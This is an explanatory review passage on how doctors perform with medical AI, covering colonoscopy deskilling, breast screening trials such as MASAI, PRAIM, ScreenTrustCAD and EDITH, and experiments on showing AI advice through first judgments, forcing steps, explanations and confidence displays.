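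Changes in the mix of patients make it hard to tell whether the AI affected patients' health. Radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10% of scans both before and after the AI was introduced. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe death rates as roughly unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days of their first scan rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, an increase too large to be chance. This doesn't show that the AI caused any deaths, because the share of scans from emergency departments also rose, from 56% to 75%, and the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic.

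### Unaided skill after exposure to AI

Mathematical models of human-AI teams mostly treat the clinician's skill as fixed. If using AI makes her less skilled, an experiment that measures her unaided performance afterwards will underestimate her original skill.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, investigated whether doctors at four centres in Poland became less skilled after using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres introduced it in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, in which they used it on some days and not on others. Nineteen doctors, with an average of about 28 years' experience, performed the colonoscopies.

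| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors' detection rate was 6 percentage points lower after the AI was introduced than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to relying on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI.

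The choice of baseline determines whether the AI seems to help. After clinics introduced it, the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found adenomas was 2.9 percentage points higher with the AI on than with it off, although this difference could be due to chance. But even with the AI on, the share was 3.1 points lower than before clinics introduced it. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that some of the benefit of AI in randomised trials comes from doctors doing worse when they have to work without it.

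Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points. If the patients had stayed the same and the doctors had kept their skills, the rate with the AI on should have been well above 28.4%, but it was lower. Either the doctors had become less skilled even when using the AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

The mix of patients probably changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free time to see more patients from their waiting lists. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they didn't know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy, so they couldn't fully adjust for changes in who came.

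The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that the extra work could have tired or rushed the doctors. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose their skills in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the fall, because detection fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates.

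The study doesn't show that patients came to harm. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, was almost the same before and after the clinics introduced the AI. But advanced adenomas were uncommon, so the study could have missed a small change.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), reports results from 2021 to 2023 at one centre that installed similar software in half of its examination rooms. Doctors' detection rate without the software didn't fall over that time. This is some evidence against a general loss of skill, but it comes from a single centre, and doctors who regularly work in rooms without the software may stay in practice.

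Even if unaided detection does fall, it may not always matter. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the work, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. They consider this dangerous only if doctors can no longer cope when the AI fails or is unavailable. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own findings as a hypothesis for rigorous trials to test.

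The letter also recommends that hospitals schedule regular work without AI and track performance with and without it separately. If a radiology department randomly chose days to work without AI, and on those days let the AI analyse the scans without showing anyone its results, its records would contain unaided diagnoses, AI diagnoses and assisted diagnoses for similar patients. With reliable follow-up, researchers could then test for complementarity in ordinary practice.

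## Prospective studies in breast cancer screening

Researchers in several countries have tested AI in breast screening programmes, where cancer occurs at its ordinary frequency. These studies are prospective, meaning that researchers planned the comparison before the women were screened. Most compare radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it. They can therefore show that radiologists perform better with AI than without it (augmentation), but usually not that they also outperform AI alone (complementarity).

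### Screening outcomes

In the control group of MASAI, a large Swedish trial, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For every 1,000 women, they recalled about 19 for further tests and found cancer in 5. Another 1.8 women per 1,000 had interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result but before the next screening or within two years. Screening therefore found about 74% of the diagnosed cancers.

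Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some cancers would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are better evidence of whether screening misses the cancers that matter. Some grow quickly after a mammogram that showed nothing, so not all of them are mistakes. They are also rare, with fewer than 100 even in a group of 50,000 women, and take years to count.

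### One reader with CAD against two readers

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported the British trial CADET II, which tested the older software, CAD. For most of the roughly 31,000 women, two readers judged the mammogram without CAD and a single reader also judged it with CAD. Of the 227 cancers found by either method, the two readers found 199 and the single reader with CAD found 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%).

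The CADET II result looks much better than the results from the US registries, where CAD made almost no difference, but the comparisons were different. The registry studies compared readers using CAD with readers not using it, so CAD had to improve accuracy to succeed. In CADET II, one reader using CAD only had to match two readers, because a programme could then use one reader instead of two. The trial also cannot show how many of the 198 cancers single readers would have found without CAD.

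CAD may still have helped single readers match double reading in CADET II, because a second reader usually adds a lot. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, the first reader had a sensitivity of 64%, while double reading had a sensitivity of 74% with almost the same specificity. If single readers in CADET II would have fallen that far short without CAD, then CAD or the extra recalls may have made up the difference. Readers in the trial may also have used CAD more carefully than radiologists do in ordinary American practice.

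### MASAI

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to double reading without AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only after they had looked at the images themselves.

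The table combines their results with the final ones, from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| False alarms per 1,000 women | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
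| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women, but false alarms rose by only seven. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The radiologists did not find more low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind least likely to become dangerous.

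The gain seems to have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports interim detection rates for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. These figures imply that radiologists found roughly 60% more cancers with AI among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the AI and came to trust it more, though even a difference this large between women screened earlier and later could be due to chance.

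The result for interval cancers is less clear. Researchers designed the trial to test whether the interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was at most 20% higher than with double reading, and the result met that criterion. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases". That was true in the trial but may not hold for AI-supported screening in general.

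Screening detected 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the combined total of screen-detected and interval cancers was 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance could explain part of this difference of 65. The rest are probably cancers that the control group's next screening would have found, or cancers that would never have caused harm. If AI mostly found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group at the next screening.

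MASAI provides strong evidence of augmentation, because radiologists using AI found more cancers than two radiologists did without it. But the published comparison does not show whether radiologists using AI also outperformed the AI alone. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. If the AI alone could have found 7 with the same number of false alarms, the team fell short of its best member, but if it could have found only 6, the team achieved complementarity.

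The radiologists often overruled the AI. They were instructed to recall women whose mammograms it rated as extra-high risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these 655 women. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists need to make the final decision. The radiologists prevented many false alarms, but they may also have dismissed some cancers among the roughly 400 women they didn't recall.

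### PRAIM

PRAIM, a German study, was much larger than MASAI but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose whether to use a viewer with AI. A woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used it. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

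The AI tagged 57% of the mammograms as normal. It also had a safety net for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist using the AI viewer judged one of these to be clear, an alert marked the suspicious area, and she had to confirm or change her decision.

The radiologists could see the normal tags before they chose a viewer. Some read the tagged mammograms with the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software had better tools for examining suspicious images. The AI group therefore contained more of the mammograms that were unlikely to show cancer.

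| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists read each mammogram and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. This more than doubled the estimated gain in cancers detected and changed the estimated effect on recall from an increase to a slight decrease, so the conclusions depend heavily on the adjustment. The researchers had to change their planned analysis and chose the new method because it worked on simulated data. They also tested it with a placebo in place of the AI and found almost no effect, but with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Since the estimated effect of AI was an 18% increase in cancers detected, a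 fairly large bias could remain.

More than half of the increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have data on interval cancers, so it is unclear how many women benefited from the earlier diagnosis.

The records of the safety net show what radiologists did with the AI's advice.

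| Step | Mammograms in the AI group |
|---|---|
| AI found the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged it clear, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her decision | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

At least 1 alert in 11 concerned a woman with cancer whose mammogram a radiologist had just judged clear. The alerts were right far more often than CAD's marks, which are almost all false in ordinary screening. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

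The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Nobody yet knows how many of those alerts were for women who had cancer, so we can't say whether the radiologists relied on the AI too little.

The radiologists also found 20 cancers on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, but they recalled 1,905 women with such mammograms to do so, or about 95 for each cancer.

PRAIM compares two radiologists, at least one of whom used AI, with two who did not. Both groups have the same number of readers, so PRAIM isolates the effect of the AI's advice better than MASAI does, although selection remains a problem. It does not compare either group with the AI alone.

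### ScreenTrustCAD

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study provides more evidence about complementarity. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of the same 55,581 women without seeing each other's answers. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists, who could see the AI's findings, met to decide whether to recall the woman. Dembrower and colleagues could then work out what would have happened with only some of the readers.

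| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found | False alarms after the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 1,379 |
| AI and one radiologist | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 1,295 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 615 |
| AI and two radiologists | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 1,447 |

The AI and one radiologist found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250 with more recalls. The AI alone found 246, and one radiologist alone could not have found 261, since even two found only 250. This is complementarity in the number of cancers found, but the design guaranteed that the pair would find at least as many as either member, because a flag from either reader was enough to send a mammogram to the meeting.

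The AI and one radiologist together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, but they also caused 680 more false alarms, or about 45 for each additional cancer. With a lower threshold, the AI alone would also have found more cancers and caused more false alarms. The study reports results at only one threshold, so it can't show whether adding a radiologist is a better way to find those 15 cancers than making the AI more sensitive.

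"AI alone" also overstates the AI's independence, because two radiologists reviewed everything it flagged. Without that review, its 3,162 flags would have led to 2,916 false alarms instead of 615. The study therefore tests whether the AI can replace the first readers, not whether it can work without radiologists. It did well in that role, finding almost as many cancers as two radiologists with about half the recalls.

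The AI and the radiologists missed different cancers. Of the 269 cancers, the AI and at least one radiologist both flagged 227, only the AI flagged 19, and only radiologists flagged 23. Combining their readings could therefore help, as long as the consensus meeting kept the correct flags.

### Correct flags that consensus meetings discard

The AI was the only reader to flag 1,898 women. The consensus meetings recalled 87 of them, and 19 of these (22%) had cancer. Among recalled women whom at least one radiologist had flagged, 15% had cancer. This suggests that participants required stronger evidence to recall a woman when only the AI had flagged her.

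Some extra doubt was reasonable, since two colleagues had already read each mammogram and seen nothing suspicious. But the meetings dismissed 1,811 flags that came only from the AI. If 1% of the women in these cases had cancer, the meetings dismissed 18 correct flags, almost as many as the 19 they acted on.

Dembrower and colleagues think this made the AI look less useful than it was. Women who weren't recalled had no further tests, so only later diagnoses can show how many cancers were dismissed at the meetings. Even then, the study can't compare interval cancer rates between the reading methods, because all three readers assessed every woman's mammograms.

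### AI-STREAM

AI-STREAM took place in South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. Like the CAD registries, AI-STREAM compared one reader using AI with one reader not using it, so it tests augmentation directly.

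The result may be more relevant to the United States than MASAI's, because a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram there too. In a comment on a newsletter by Topol, a co-author of the 2007 CAD registry study warns against applying Swedish results to the United States. American radiologists recall more healthy women than Swedish radiologists do and often use three-dimensional mammography.

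The systematic review reports an average gain of 13% in cancers detected across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, but recommends against using that figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

### Which parts of the workflow produced the gains

| Study | What the software did | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| CADET II | Marked suspicious areas for one reader | Two readers without CAD |
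| MASAI | Decided whether one or two radiologists would read, and showed them scores and marks | Two radiologists without AI |
| PRAIM | Tagged normal mammograms and questioned some clear results | Two radiologists without AI |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Read independently, then showed its findings to the consensus meeting | Two radiologists without AI as first readers |
| AI-STREAM | Advised one radiologist | One radiologist without AI |

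AI can help a screening programme by deciding how many radiologists read each mammogram, by reading mammograms independently, or by advising the radiologist. MASAI used it to allocate readers and to advise them. Allocation explains the reduced workload, because only 7% of the mammograms went to two radiologists. But removing a second reader can't find more cancers unless the lighter workload makes radiologists more attentive. The additional cancers therefore probably came from the advice, which included the risk scores, the marks and the instruction to recall most women at extra-high risk. MASAI can't show how much each contributed.

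Hernström and colleagues wanted the risk scores to influence the radiologists. A radiologist who knows that cancer is common among high-scoring mammograms should be more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall women with low ones, as an ideal Bayesian would be. But the shadow that worries the radiologist may also be the reason the score is high, and treating the two as independent evidence would be signal dependence neglect. If this happened in MASAI, it didn't noticeably increase false alarms overall.

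In ScreenTrustCAD, the first readers never saw the AI's answer, so it could not mislead them. Radiologists weighed that answer only at the consensus meeting, where they seem to have trusted it too little. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger in MASAI partly because its radiologists had the AI's information while reading, although the two studies also used different software.

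### EDITH

The UK has begun a trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), that will compare two of these arrangements with double reading. It had started recruiting at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites, by 23 November 2026, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. Nearly 700,000 women are due to take part. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

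The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups. Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of them:

- In the control group, two experts read each mammogram without AI.
- In the replacement group, one expert reads the mammogram, and the AI then takes the place of the second.
- In the triage group, the AI reads first. One expert reads the mammograms it rates as low risk and two read those it rates as high risk, all with its rating in view. Mammograms with a very high score always go to arbitration, where one or more experts make the final decision.

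Each centre will use all three methods and one randomly chosen AI product. EDITH can therefore show whether replacing a reader or using triage improves on double reading in the UK. The researchers will look for at least one more cancer detected per 1,000 women, about the gain in MASAI, and no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. They plan to compare each AI group with the control group, but the design would also allow them to compare replacement with triage.

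The first results won't include interval cancers. Recruitment is due to continue until November 2028, and the researchers want about three years of follow-up after that, so the full results are unlikely before late 2031. Even this trial may be too small to detect a modest reduction in interval cancers. At MASAI's rates, with 220,000 women in each group, there would be about 341 interval cancers with AI and 387 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The UK's three-year gap between screenings should help, because more interval cancers will have time to appear.

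EDITH will test augmentation. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), the trial aims to find out whether experts do better with AI than without it. No group will rely on AI alone, which matters because the AI could be the better reader. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which used past mammograms from five UK screening services, Google's AI had a sensitivity of 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and a slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). These sensitivities are low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted many cancers that appeared after screening.

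Towards the end of EDITH, the researchers will run several AI systems on stored mammograms from the trial. Comparing those results with the decisions of the experts who used AI on the same women could test for complementarity. The test would still favour the experts, because a cancer that only the AI detects will count as a correct detection only if someone later diagnoses it.

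## Tests of changes to how AI advice is shown

The screening studies mostly changed who reads a mammogram. A hospital can also keep the same readers and change what the doctor sees on the screen, or when she sees it. She still combines the evidence herself, and the change is meant to help her do it more like an ideal Bayesian would.

| Design | Behaviour it targets | What it tries to give the doctor |
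|---|---|---|
| First judgment before advice | Letting the AI's answer replace or anchor her own | A probability of her own |
| Cognitive forcing | Accepting advice without thinking about it | Enough thought to apply what she knows to each case |
| Explanations | Accepting good and bad advice alike | A way to check whether this answer is right |
| Confidence or uncertainty displays | Trusting every output equally | The AI's reliability on this case |
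| Training and warnings | Trusting the AI too much or too little in general | The AI's accuracy and usual mistakes |

None of these designs directly tells the doctor how much of the AI's evidence she has already taken into account.

A design that only makes the doctor more sceptical can also lower her accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a doctor who can't tell when the AI is right and follows it in half of the 210 disagreements gets 825 cases right. If a warning makes her follow it in only 30% of them, she accepts 24 wrong answers instead of 40, which would look like a success in an experiment on overreliance. But she also rejects 91 good corrections instead of 65, and her total falls to 815.

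### A first judgment before the advice

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight answered first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first judgment | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
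| Correct on all findings | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| False alarms | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Findings missed | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% | |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% | |

(The last two rows cover only the findings on which radiologists are most likely to agree with each other.)

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice resisted wrong advice slightly better but made less use of right advice. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are accurate, showing the advice immediately is better whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

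Neither group was as accurate as the AI alone, so neither achieved complementarity on that measure. But accuracy is a poor guide here, because a radiologist who never reported any finding would have been right 93% of the time. Both groups missed slightly fewer findings than the AI, though again the difference could be due to chance.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including 5% of those that disagreed with the AI, so the advice can have changed their accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Answering first did keep their initial judgments independent, since the advice could not cut short a search they had already finished. But Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case felt like an interruption, which made the advice easier to disregard. Radiologists may also have anchored on their own answers.

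The reference standard adds some uncertainty. It was the majority opinion of 10 to 13 radiologists, and the researchers deliberately chose X-rays on which those radiologists had disagreed, so some of the AI's "wrong" answers may have been defensible. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), changing the reference standard changed the conclusions about reliance, even though the participants, images and AI outputs stayed the same.

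Doctors who treat people can be just as hard to persuade. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 223 dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw a simulated AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions.

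The dermatologists were right in 64% of cases before seeing the AI's rating and 65% after. Copying the AI would have made them right in 79%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected only 139 of 1,384 answers (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept 487 of 569 answers (86%). They therefore rarely overrelied on the AI but often underrelied on it.

The scoring may slightly exaggerate the underreliance, because it counted any rating between 41 and 60 out of 100 as wrong. A doctor who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion, for example, got no credit. But such large moves must have been uncommon, because on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating.

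Making these doctors trust the AI more would probably not have fully solved the problem. Dermatologists who trusted it more accepted more of its good corrections, but they also gave up more of their own correct answers.

Answering first doesn't always lead to this much underreliance, so the order of the answers is only part of the explanation. Doctors who had already answered accepted 16% of good corrections in the knee MRI study, 48% in the kidney trial and 81% in the small study of spinal fractures. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors after reading a language model's suggestions. The paper also tested having the AI take part during the doctors' reasoning, and accuracy rose substantially either way. The trial of a custom GPT-4 system also found gains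 whether the doctor or the AI answered first.

Even when doctors keep their first answer, AI can change how sure they are of it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They changed their category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually becoming more confident. Some of these changes may come from looking twice, since no group reread the mammograms without AI.

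### Steps that make the user think

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that interrupts quick acceptance of the AI's answer, such as asking for a first judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared this step with two others in an experiment with 199 online workers, who were not recruited as medical experts. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

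Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
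| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals on which the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing step. The forcing step therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. But overall scores were almost the same, which implies that it also made people reject more good advice. Buçinca and colleagues don't report the last row, but it can be calculated from the other two because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. All the teams scored higher than people alone and much lower than the AI, which scored 75%.

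The three forcing steps did not differ significantly. People least liked the designs that most reduced overreliance, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy demanding mental work. A hospital would also have to consider the time, since a 30-second wait on each mammogram would add more than eight hours for every 1,000 mammograms.

There is less evidence about clinicians, but requiring a click to see the AI's advice clearly doesn't prevent overreliance by itself. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists had to press a button to see the AI's category for a mammogram, and they did so in 84% of cases. They were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. Every group had the button, so the experiment can't show whether the radiologists would have done even worse without it.

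### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the user check the AI's reasoning and reject advice that rests on a mistake. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with online workers, who judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive and answered law-school admission questions. Earlier studies had used AIs that were much better than people, which left little room for a team to outperform the AI alone, so Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person.

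Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. Teams beat their best member on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy on any of them.

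On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining only the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which is understandable because such an explanation is an argument for one side. Bansal and colleagues also tried giving arguments for the two likeliest answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but those who rightly doubted it still had to find the correct answer, and overall accuracy didn't improve.

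These conditions favoured complementarity more than a clinic usually does. Participants learned the right answer after every question, and for the reviews they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they couldn't reach by copying the AI. The experiment also doesn't show how much the confidence figures contributed, because no group saw the AI's answer without them.

Results with clinicians are mixed. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave some radiologists a heat map, and others both a heat map and a chart of how features such as a mass's shape had influenced the AI. Neither significantly changed the radiologists' errors. Over the whole experiment, the radiologists were right 64% of the time and the simulated AI 73%, so the team fell well short of its best member. The radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds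 in only 9%. The experiment divided 92 people among seven groups, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Only 11 of the 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and 3 of those 11 also found signs of overreliance or a related bias.

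Some researchers measure only whether clinicians like an explanation. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists were more willing to adopt a simulated AI for staging lung cancer when it came with explanations. Explanations might help a hospital introduce good software, but the online experiments suggest that they can also make bad advice more persuasive.

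### Confidence and uncertainty displays

Showing the AI's confidence should help if that confidence is low mainly when the AI is wrong, and if the doctor does better than the AI on those cases. The doctor can then follow the AI when its confidence is high and otherwise use her own judgment. In the earlier meta-analysis, teams that saw the AI's confidence came somewhat closer to their best member, though the difference could have been due to chance.

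The second condition often fails. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence did not improve people's decisions, because people also struggled with the cases on which the AI was unsure, which is again the problem of shared errors. The same paper describes research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer of an AI's answers, both right and wrong, but did not make them more accurate.

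The first condition can fail too, because an AI sometimes gives a wrong prediction with high confidence. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified images of blood cells with an AI that displayed an uncertainty score. The researchers included wrong predictions with both high and low scores. The experts agreed with the AI in 12 of 30 responses to wrong predictions. The experiment had no group without the scores, so it can't show whether the scores helped.

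The experts then saw an explanation of what had made the AI uncertain. For some of the wrong predictions made with high confidence, they trusted the AI more after seeing the explanation because, they said, it matched their own sources of uncertainty. They may have treated a shared doubt as independent evidence.

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* found that showing radiologists a heat map together with the AI's certainty raised their accuracy on suspicious breast findings by 2.8% (95% confidence interval 1.5% to 4.0%). A heat map alone did not help. How certain the AI was influenced whether radiologists changed a diagnosis more than anything else did.

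*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system presented at the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) meeting that ended on 3 December 2026. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and her colleagues developed the system, which sorts the AI's outputs into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone. For outputs in the uncertain zone, it advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

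| | Radiologists alone | With standard AI | With the three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Cleared women who had no cancer | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

(Hall's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%.)

Specificity and AUC did not change significantly. A real rise of 33 points in sensitivity with no loss of specificity would normally raise the AUC too, so the study may have been too small to measure these reliably. Radiologists may also have become more willing to recall women. Bahl says larger reader studies are needed.

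The test set must also have contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, more than 99% of the women radiologists clear are healthy, even if the radiologists miss a third of the cancers. Hall doesn't report how the AI scored on its own or how often radiologists followed its wrong outputs. The result is therefore promising evidence of augmentation, but it doesn't establish complementarity or a reduction in automation bias.

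An uncertainty display can also change doctors' trust in an AI without anyone learning whether the change is justified. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on MRI scans. When the AI's uncertainty was shown, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 seconds to 39. Unless the AI's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes, the physicians had no good reason to trust it more or check less carefully.

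### Training and warnings

Doctors could also learn about an AI's accuracy and usual mistakes before using it. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, radiologists took one of several tutorials, assessed lung nodules on CT scans, then saw the AI's output and could revise their assessments. Neither the type of tutorial nor the type of output significantly affected what they did. They changed their estimate of malignancy in 32 of 140 assessments and their follow-up advice in 12.

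Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some radiologists a video about the promise of medical AI, some a video about its pitfalls, and others a video about both. The radiologists' errors did not differ significantly among these groups and a group that watched no video.

These videos were about medical AI in general. A doctor who learns only that AI can be wrong has no reason to doubt one answer more than another, so she can only adjust her trust in all of them. Donahue and colleagues' model implies that to beat the AI, she needs to know which kinds of case she judges better than it does. If the software often missed faint cancers in dense breasts, for example, telling her that might be more useful.

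Warnings have had more effect on people without medical training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made non-experts less likely to absorb an AI's bias during a simulated medical task. Physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, according to *Doctors vs. Algorithms*.

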